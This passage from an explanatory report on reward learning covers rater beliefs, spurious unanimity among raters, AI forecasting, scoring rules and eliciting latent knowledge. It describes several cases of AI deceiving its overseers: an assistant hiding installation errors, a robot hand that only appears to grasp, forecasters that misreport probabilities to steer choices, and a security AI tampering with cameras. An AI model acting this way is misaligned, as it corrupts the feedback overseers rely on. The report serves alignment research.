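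Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, solve the problem by also asking what the person would choose if the states had stated probabilities. Because these probabilities are known, the hypothetical choices reveal the person's values, and the real choices then reveal the beliefs. Asking raters to value a described outcome is a simple version of this method, since the raters are told to treat the outcome as certain.

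### Modelling what raters believe

Developers could instead keep the ordinary ratings and make explicit assumptions about raters' beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from choices. Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Where the goal is obvious, they can infer people's beliefs from their choices. For example, tennis players want to win the point, so the way they serve reveals what they expect to happen.

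These methods can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. People generally know what their local roads are like, so assuming that their beliefs are accurate does little harm in this case. When raters judge advice on medicine or careers, a developer can't assume it knows either their beliefs or their values.

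*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that jointly infers people's beliefs, values and susceptibility to temptation. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route that would tempt her. Or she may have wanted to eat at a noodle shop along the way, not knowing it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

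In another test, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she really preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human participants came to the same conclusion. The model therefore reasons somewhat as people do, but the diner was fictional, so the test could not show whether either was right. The method also depends on a list of possible errors that the researchers wrote in advance, prior probabilities for each, and a formula for random mistakes.

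Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested their view that raters consider what they expect to happen next as well as the reward so far. One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that has just avoided a wall but was scraped. If only the reward so far counted, the first car would score higher because it has not hit anything yet.

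Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between clips of a delivery van in a simple computer game. A model based on how far each clip fell short of the best possible driving predicted their choices better than one that added up the reward during the clip. The models' average prediction errors were 0.57 and 0.62, where random guessing scores 0.69, so even the better model left much of people's choices unexplained. The better model also assumes that raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. It calculates the future from the game's true rules, so it accounts for raters' forecasts by assuming they are correct. This was reasonable for participants who had just learned the rules by playing, but much less so for people rating advice on unfamiliar subjects.

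*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that raters know what happened. It describes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A trusting rater then gives the clean log a good rating, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The researchers ask whether a developer could correct for this if they knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log.

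A developer who knows exactly what a rater believes can sometimes work out the rater's values from their feedback. In general, though, Lang and colleagues prove that the developer can learn only the average value of the possibilities the rater has in mind. In their example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, valuing them at 1 and 0 produces the same rating as valuing both at 0.5. The developer therefore can't tell from any amount of feedback on these logs whether the rater minds the assistant switching off error messages.

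Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated rater in four cases. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the feedback would determine the values if the assumed beliefs were correct. Both results require a full description of the rater's beliefs and a fixed formula for how those beliefs lead to choices.

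Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the description more manageable. They assume that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, and not in terms of complete histories. In a well-known early experiment, the hand was only in front of the ball, and from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew about this mistake could credit the good rating to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball. In their model,

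rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature), summed over all features

The ratings determine how much a rater values each feature if the rater sees enough cases in which their beliefs about how strong each feature is vary independently. If a rater always believes that an answer is as accurate as it is polite, nobody can tell from the ratings which of the two qualities the rater values.

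For this to work, the developer has to know which features the rater uses, how strongly each is actually present, and how strongly the rater believes it is present. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can express the rater's features and beliefs, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. They did not test this theoretical proposal.

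Even an accurate model of raters' beliefs could go out of date during training, because those beliefs depend on how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

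| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them, even though they were instructed to look facts up. The researchers' checks are not a perfect standard, but the gap between their findings and the crowdworkers' is large. Assertive answers also tended to receive higher overall ratings, so training a policy on such ratings rewards assertiveness. If the policy becomes more assertive as a result, a belief model fitted to its earlier, more cautious answers would underestimate how many errors raters miss.

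### Spurious unanimity

Developers usually pool the ratings of many people, and agreement between raters looks like a good sign. Suppose a city asks an assistant whether to close a shopping street to cars. Rater A owns a café there, wants only for the street to become busier, and thinks the closure has a 90% chance of making it busier. Rater B lives above the shops, wants only for the street not to become busier, and thinks that chance is 10%. Each values their preferred result at 1, the opposite result at 0, and leaving the street as it is at 0.6.

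Both raters approve of closing the street because each expects a value of 0.9 from closing it and 0.6 from leaving it alone. But if they shared a single probability p that it would become busier, closing it would be worth p to A and 1 − p to B. A would favour closing only if p were above 0.6, and B only if p were below 0.4, so they could not both favour it. Whatever happens to the traffic, closing the street will give one of them 1 and the other 0, an average of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from leaving it alone.

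Averaging the ratings hides this. For any group of raters,

average approval = approval based on average beliefs and average values + Σ cov(p(o), u(o))

where cov(p(o), u(o)) is the covariance across raters between the probability they give an outcome and the value they put on it. In the example, 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4. The extra 0.4 arises because each rater expects what they want. Wishful thinking of this kind raises average approval, however many raters take part.

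The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argues that the principle loses its force when people agree on an action only because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out, as A's and B's do. The freedom of two adults to take a gamble they both want is a good reason not to forbid private bets. But an assistant advising a city is making a recommendation, which should not rest on two forecasts that cannot both be right. If the assistant told A and B the true probability and they believed it, at least one of them would stop supporting the closure.

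Economists had already found that the Pareto principle conflicts with separating beliefs from values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider a group that chooses the action with the highest expected value and meets four conditions:

1. The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
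2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
4. The group never chooses an action when every member prefers another.

If the procedure has to work for any mixture of beliefs and values, the group must always adopt one particular member's probabilities. Even then, the group may leave the street open when both A and B want to close it. If it adopts A's 90% and weighs their values equally, closing the street scores 0.5 and leaving it open scores 0.6. The group would close the street only if A's values had more than 62.5% of the weight.

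*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) relaxes the fourth condition by applying the Pareto principle only to choices whose results depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This excludes cases such as a duel that both men want to fight because each is sure he will win. The paper also assumes that every member and the group maximise expected utility, and that events can be divided into ever less likely ones. Under these conditions, the group's probabilities must be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted combination of its members' values. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could rely mostly on its best-informed members for the facts while giving everyone an equal say on values.

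Developers who split the feedback therefore have to accept that training will sometimes favour an answer that every rater would have rejected. This is easy to defend in cases like the street, where the raters would no longer agree if they had an accurate forecast. The sleeping pills are a harder case. If every rater puts the risk of stopping at once at 5%, they agree on the facts as well as on the advice, and even the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to follow their advice. Using a machine forecast of 40% overrides that agreement. Developers could treat the forecaster as an extra member of the group, with a large weight on probabilities and none on values, so that the group is no longer unanimous about the risk. But the theorem does not determine how much weight to give the forecaster, which depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

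## Forecasting the consequences of an AI's answers

Developers can learn little about a forecaster's accuracy from a single event. If the forecaster puts the chance of harm from withdrawal at 40%, that estimate could be right whether or not the patient is harmed. Developers therefore need a score that they can average over many forecasts and that a forecaster cannot improve by misreporting its estimate.

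### How to score a probability

The most common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 40%, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the patient is harmed and 0.4² = 0.16 otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the score works as a penalty.

Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p. Its expected penalty is

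q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 40%, reporting 40% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting 7% gives 0.35. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, only the true probability gives the best expected score.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. Calibration is necessary for a forecaster to be useful, but it is not enough. Suppose 100 patients suddenly stop taking their pills. Half are light users, of whom 10% suffer harm, and half are heavy users, of whom 70% do. A forecaster that gives every patient a 40% chance of harm is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish heavy users from light users.

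| Forecaster | Light users | Heavy users | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same chance | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Tells the groups apart | 10% | 70% | Yes | 0.15 |
| Tells them apart but is overconfident | 0% | 80% | No | 0.16 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a standard formula that divides the average score into these parts:

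Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty, here 0.24, is the score a forecaster would get by giving everyone the overall rate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different risks. The overconfident forecaster gets 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16. Resolution matters most for training an assistant, because a forecaster that gives stopping and tapering the same 40% risk doesn't help choose between them, even if it is well calibrated.

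To train a forecaster, a developer can ask a model for probabilities on questions that already have answers, then adjust the model to lower its average penalty for inaccuracy. The model must not have read about the results, or its accuracy will reflect memory instead of skill. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, startups give their systems snapshots of old information and rerun the same questions to see which changes would have improved the forecasts.

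### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast ordinary public events almost as well as the best people do. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on its benchmark ForecastBench. According to its *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better.

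The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

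Direct contests give similar results. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the site's users had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals individually still beat every bot.

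Critics suspect that some of this skill comes from market prices. Many ForecastBench questions are taken from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but an independent analysis, Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), supports the concern. It found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the prices they saw, and neither had the superforecasters' median.

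There is no market price for what will happen to someone who follows an assistant's advice, so a forecaster that depends on market prices would be of little use in training. But copying prices cannot easily explain how well AI systems do on ForecastBench's other questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records. AI systems matched superforecasters on those questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

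### Forecasts for answers that nobody has tried

Training requires conditional forecasts. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the forecaster predicts what would happen after each one. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to this task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional ones, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

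Even a good answer to a conditional question may reflect correlation instead of the action's effect, as with Hanson's markets. Nobody can replay real history to check, so researchers use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations trade, fight and build cities. They save a game, change one thing, and continue the game both with and without the change.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven language models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their measure of how well a model predicts the size of an effect is

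capture = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 technologies and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by predicting no change. Most got the direction right more often than chance, but they overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebo changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

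The game's randomness limits the best achievable score to about 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, so better background knowledge helps. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had more encouraging results in an earlier project, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold, and found a positive average "intervention gain" for all nine models. They call these results demonstrations, and a computer game may be a poor guide to how people respond to advice. Still, a forecaster that overreacts to trivial changes would give bad training feedback, because the policy would learn to copy features of answers that make no difference to the consequences.

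Most candidate answers never produce an outcome to compare with the forecast. In OpenAI's original recipe, for example, nobody acted on the answers the model wrote during training. Once an assistant is in use, a user usually sees only one answer to each question and may ignore it.

When people do act, the results can take years. In the Freeciv tests by Lee and colleagues, the average error in predicting quantities was 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. They also describe a related analysis of forecasts for civilisations' treasuries, in which about half of the results at the longest horizons fell below levels that the model had predicted they would fall below only 10% of the time. There is hardly any evidence on forecasts of real events decades away. Astral Codex Ten mentions one promising study of 25-year forecasts, made by humans. Forecasters also do badly when the past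 is a poor guide. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. This was one of a series of underestimates of AI progress.

Some outcomes have no agreed measure. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The first gave a 7% chance and the second 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10% depending on the wording. These forecasts are reassuringly close, but the first system's answer included the caveat that the country does not routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to settle the question. It is even harder to settle whether someone has regained enthusiasm for their career.

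That forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At the same price, forecasts for two answers to each of the 31,000 prompts in the last stage of OpenAI's recipe would cost about $500,000. A developer would probably have to train a cheaper model to imitate the forecaster, and that model would add errors of its own.

### Checks that need no outcome

Forecasts have to fit together logically, and developers can test this without waiting for results. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules, including

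P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a user will stop their pills at once, a 40% chance of harm if they do, and a 10% chance of both. These forecasts conflict, because the chance of both should be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This check is especially useful here because it can test a conditional forecast even if the user never stops.

Models that broke this rule less also tended to forecast better. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Other rules were less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be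 better at both following the rules and forecasting.

Consistency is also a poor training target. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the consistency rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can satisfy several of these rules by answering 50% to every question.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests many rules at once by calculating how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against a model's forecasts. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a gambler could buy those two bets, sell the third, and profit whatever the stock did. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across 15 models, and models with more coherent forecasts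 again tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse.

Neither test can detect an error shared by all of a forecaster's answers. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are perfectly coherent. Similarly, a forecaster that understated withdrawal harm in its answer to every related question would pass.

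Researchers have also designed prediction markets that don't require anyone to know the true outcome, because they pay traders according to how well their forecasts match those of later traders. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) concludes that these markets give traders an incentive to report their real beliefs only if the traders share a common prior, meaning they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. People who disagree about rent control usually don't have a common prior, and although copies of one AI model might, they would also share its mistakes.

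### How a forecaster can gain by steering the choice

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect which event the developer scores. Hudson (2024) explains the problem in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), retold here as a medical decision. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. A doctor asks a forecaster about both and uses the treatment with the higher forecast. Only that treatment produces a result, so only its forecast gets a score.

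| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment chosen | Patients cured | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster improves its score by understating how well treatment A works, because B's results are easier to predict. The doctor then chooses B, so half as many patients recover, and nobody discovers that the forecast was false because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm's own version uses a logarithmic score, with the same result. They proved that if the doctor always chooses the treatment with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that ignores which results the doctor wants) removes the problem.

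The problem also affects decision markets, in which prices determine the action. As Brown and McCormick note, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen. In futarchy, this is possible because bets on rejected options are cancelled.

In AI training, a forecaster that gained from predictability would favor advice with predictable results. Opening a café might succeed or fail, while staying in a steady job usually changes little. The forecaster would make the café look worse than it is, and the policy would learn to recommend staying.

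A forecaster that learns only from old records cannot influence the results, so its training never directly rewards steering them. Hudson describes several ways steering could still appear. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might try many forecasters in use and keep the one that scores best. A model trained on old records might also behave differently once it can affect decisions.

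### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to choose partly at random. On Hudson's account, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts for every action if each has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the doctor uses the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the forecaster's penalty by the probability of choosing the treatment that was used. The probability of choosing each treatment then cancels out, so the forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of the penalties for A and B, whichever looks better. With honest forecasts, the expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Reporting 20% for A raises it to 0.53.

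The drawback is that one patient in ten gets the treatment that looks worse. Cutting this to one in a thousand would expose fewer patients to it, but the doctor would have to multiply the rare penalties by 1,000 and would need far more cases to average out the noise. Few doctors would agree to use a dangerous treatment at random, even rarely. Developers have an advantage over doctors because a language model already picks its answers partly at random and with known probabilities. But any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so in practice developers would have to draw from a short list of candidates.

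Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead use a decision scoring rule. As Hudson describes it, the forecaster recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to the value of the result. If a cure is worth 1, the forecaster can expect 0.5 from recommending A and 0.25 from recommending B, so it recommends A.

The results then need a value, which the outcome value model could supply under split feedback, but that would train the forecaster towards the same goal as the policy. If raters overvalued some outcome, the forecaster and the policy would both be rewarded for bringing it about. Hudson raises a similar worry about outcomes that change what the decision maker wants or can honestly report. A recommendation alone also leaves out the probabilities, which developers may want to inspect.

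Hudson's own solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. With two, each forecaster's score is

score = rival's penalty − own penalty

The two forecasters' scores always add up to zero. The decision maker takes the more favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters report 20% for A and 25% for B. The doctor uses B, and both score zero. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for A, the doctor uses A. That forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it gains 0.09. A forecaster also loses by exaggerating. If it reports 60% for B to get B chosen, an honest rival who reports 25% beats it by 0.12. Steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment now gives a forecaster no advantage, because it lowers both penalties by the same amount.

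Hudson proves that, with at least two forecasters, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that action. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster could improve its score by changing only its own forecast. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers should not expect honest conditional forecasts to arise by accident.

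The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters will not know them, and two that learned from the same misleading records may make the same error without either losing points. Someone must also observe what happens after the chosen action.

The basic theorem does not guarantee accurate forecasts for rejected actions. This is the most serious limitation for training, because a policy needs to learn from bad answers as well as good ones. Hudson proposes choosing at random among the actions the decision maker would be willing to take. These need not include disastrous actions, which Chen and colleagues' scheme requires.

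Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with better predicted outcomes. Hudson set up the training so that forecasters could gain by influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at the same point. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

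In a second experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced the steering faster, and by more, than just removing the reward for steering. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but only in a very simple world where every probability is known. Hudson lists testing on real-world data as a next step.

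### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect events directly. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Hudson gives the example of inflation forecasts, which change how people spend and therefore change inflation.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and worried customers react so that

actual chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.8 × published forecast

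| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 50% turns out to be accurate, but it gets the worst score. A forecaster gets the best score by publishing 0% or 100%, although both are wrong and publishing 100% makes a run very likely. The Brier score is strictly proper only when the forecast doesn't affect the probabilities.

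Conditional forecasts avoid this problem if a forecast affects the world only through the action someone takes in response, but they bring back the incentive to steer. Developers can also keep the forecasts private and use them only in training. The problem returns if the assistant tells a user that their café has a 30% chance of success, since the user may then invest less. It can also return when many people get the same advice. For example, a forecaster trained on data from the few visitors to a quiet beach will be wrong about the beach once an assistant has recommended it to a million people.

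### Checking a forecaster

Developers can check a forecaster when results arrive within weeks or months and users agree to report them. Large errors show up in small samples. If a forecaster puts the chance of withdrawal harm at 7% and the true figure is 40%, the forecast implies three or four cases among 50 users who stop at once, but about 20 will occur. Reliably detecting an error of three percentage points takes roughly 2,000 users. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that even a Brier score advantage of 0.02 over market prices takes about 350 settled forecasts to establish.

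Small errors matter because training depends on the difference between the forecasts for two answers. If tapering is better than stopping by one point in a hundred, an error too small to detect can train the policy to favor stopping. Developers can reduce this risk by giving little weight to small differences. They can also use the placebo test from the Freeciv experiments, by rearranging an answer without altering its advice and checking whether the forecast changes.

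Short-term checks give less assurance about forecasts that nobody will ever settle. A forecaster could be accurate about the first month after a career change and biased about the next ten years, and its measured record would look the same as an honest forecaster's. If developers wait until the forecasts are made and then choose at random which ones to check, the forecaster can't be careful only with those. But developers can choose only from questions that someone is able to settle, and a capable forecaster can often recognize those questions.

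## Describing outcomes to the people who rate them

An accurate forecast can still mislead the people who rate it, because someone has to choose which facts to include in the description of each outcome, what period and which people to cover, and what format to use.

### Which facts to include

In the sleeping-pill example, the forecast chance of withdrawal harm is 40% after stopping at once and 5% after tapering. Suppose everyone who suffers this harm recovers within a few weeks, and is off the pill and sleeping well by the end of the three months. If the description covers only whether the person still takes the pill and how well they sleep in the third month, raters can't distinguish these people from those who came off the pill without trouble, so they value both results at 1.

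| Does the description include withdrawal harm? | Expected value of stopping at once | Expected value of tapering |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| No | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The policy would learn to recommend stopping immediately, even though every statement in the shorter description is true and the forecaster's probabilities for both variables are correct.

Learning a single fact can change real ratings considerably. In an online study, Liang and colleagues had people shop with help from a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Right after deciding whether to buy, participants gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and the average fell to 2.65. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new, so they couldn't know whether the chatbot had put them off a product that would have suited them.

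Developers could look for omissions by giving some raters a longer description of the same outcome. If an extra fact changes the ratings, it belongs in the standard description. This only works for facts that someone thinks to test, and choosing which facts to test is partly a value judgement, as it was in Denver.

The period a description covers matters for the same reason. Two weeks after an abrupt stop, a description would be full of withdrawal symptoms. After three months those symptoms have gone, and after two years the main difference may be how many people are back on the pill. Describing the outcome at all three dates keeps the choice of date from favouring one answer, but the later forecasts will be less reliable.

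The advice can also affect people other than the user. Someone who sleeps badly during withdrawal may drive to work drowsy, which endangers other drivers. When many people follow the same advice, an average can hide who gains and who loses. "Users sleep ten minutes longer on average" is true if everyone gains ten minutes, or if 90% gain half an hour and 10% lose nearly three hours.

### One story, several stories or a table

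In Liang and colleagues' method, raters see one simulated story per conversation. A single story is easy to read, and over many conversations each result appears about as often as forecast. If raters score each story separately, the average score approaches the expected value.

Comparing single stories is riskier. Suppose tapering always gives decent sleep, while a new remedy gives slightly better sleep 95% of the time and causes permanent injury the other 5%. A rater who compares one story about each will prefer the remedy about 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the remedy a score about 2.9 points higher, however terrible the injury is.

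Showing raters several stories at once helps them see common outcomes but not rare ones. Tapering has a 5% risk of harm, yet a set of ten stories about it will include no cases of harm about 60% of the time. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, raters would need about 3,000 stories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A table of probabilities can include rare outcomes, but raters then have to weigh small probabilities, which a computer does better. Splitting the feedback avoids this by having people rate each possible outcome separately. This works less well when people care about the risk itself. For example, a city's residents might object to a plan that puts all the danger on one neighbourhood, even if the expected harm is low.

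Stories also need details that nobody forecast. If the forecast is only "relapse", the story still has to describe a specific person and what happens to them. Developers can average the ratings of several stories about the same outcome, which reduces the effect of random details but not of a consistently cheerful style. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to the forecasting model may also miss long chains of cause and effect.

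### The guarded diamond

Even a well-chosen list of facts is little use if the answers match what people would believe instead of what happened. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the task of getting a model to report the information it has "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain this task in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary building that protects a diamond.

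An AI controls a building's security devices. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan that scores best. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to rely on the footage.

Some plans produce footage that looks good even though the diamond has been stolen, for example because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor forecasts this footage accurately, so a scoring rule would not penalise it. Extra cameras help up to a point, but a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool those too.

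To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. ARC wants to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions using those calculations. The obvious method is to train it on cases where people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the building.
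- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

| Situation | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case: the thief fails | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training case: the thief succeeds openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| New case: the thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

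If people label some training cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same thing could happen with advice. Suppose developers learn about outcomes from a questionnaire after three months. A patient who now drinks every evening to get to sleep might truthfully write that they have stopped the pill and sleep well. A forecaster may need to account for the drinking to predict the patient's later health. A human simulator would still describe the patient as someone reading the questionnaire would.

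Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by proposing a training method and then searching for cases where it would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the building, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. This exposes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could pass by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent, and it would still miss tricks beyond human understanding. Another proposal is to favour simple reporters, on the grounds that simulating human reasoning is complicated. But translating the predictor's picture of the world may be harder still if that picture is complicated enough.

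Consistency checks could also help detect a human simulator. Suppose an innocent-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, and people don't know that it affects the camera. The diamond will look safe about half the time, and people who see it looking safe will consider tampering and successful protection equally likely. The human simulator will therefore assign each a 25% chance overall, with almost no chance of both. This strange pattern could reveal the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues also describe how a bad reporter might adjust its answers to pass the checks.

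### Narrow questions

ARC restricts the problem to narrow questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have an answer that would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond still in the room?" qualifies. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, it would be unclear whether this was theft, so ARC sets such cases aside. It also excludes "How good are the consequences of this action?", although it calls this the natural question to ask when guiding an AI.

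Narrow questions can still reveal a lot, because they can be about causes. If someone secretly replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair. But the claim "the chair looks the same because nobody touched it" is clearly false.

Christiano and colleagues think narrow questions might be enough to guide even a very powerful AI. They sketch a scheme in which a person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they get fed, and which future version of themselves they would trust with later decisions. Each future self then does the same. The description they judge covers a short period and mainly one person, and wiser people settle the long-term questions later. Small errors could accumulate, and the scheme fails if something manipulates the later selves' judgement.

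Limiting descriptions to narrow facts, such as whether the person went to hospital, suits split feedback because the forecaster is not asked to make value judgements. But such descriptions could leave out what the user cared about most, such as renewed enthusiasm for a career.

### Raw records and summaries

A description can stay close to the measurements or sum them up. The same three months after an abrupt stop might look like this:

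| Level | Description | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Sensor readings every 30 seconds, eight hours a night | About 86,000 readings for one person |
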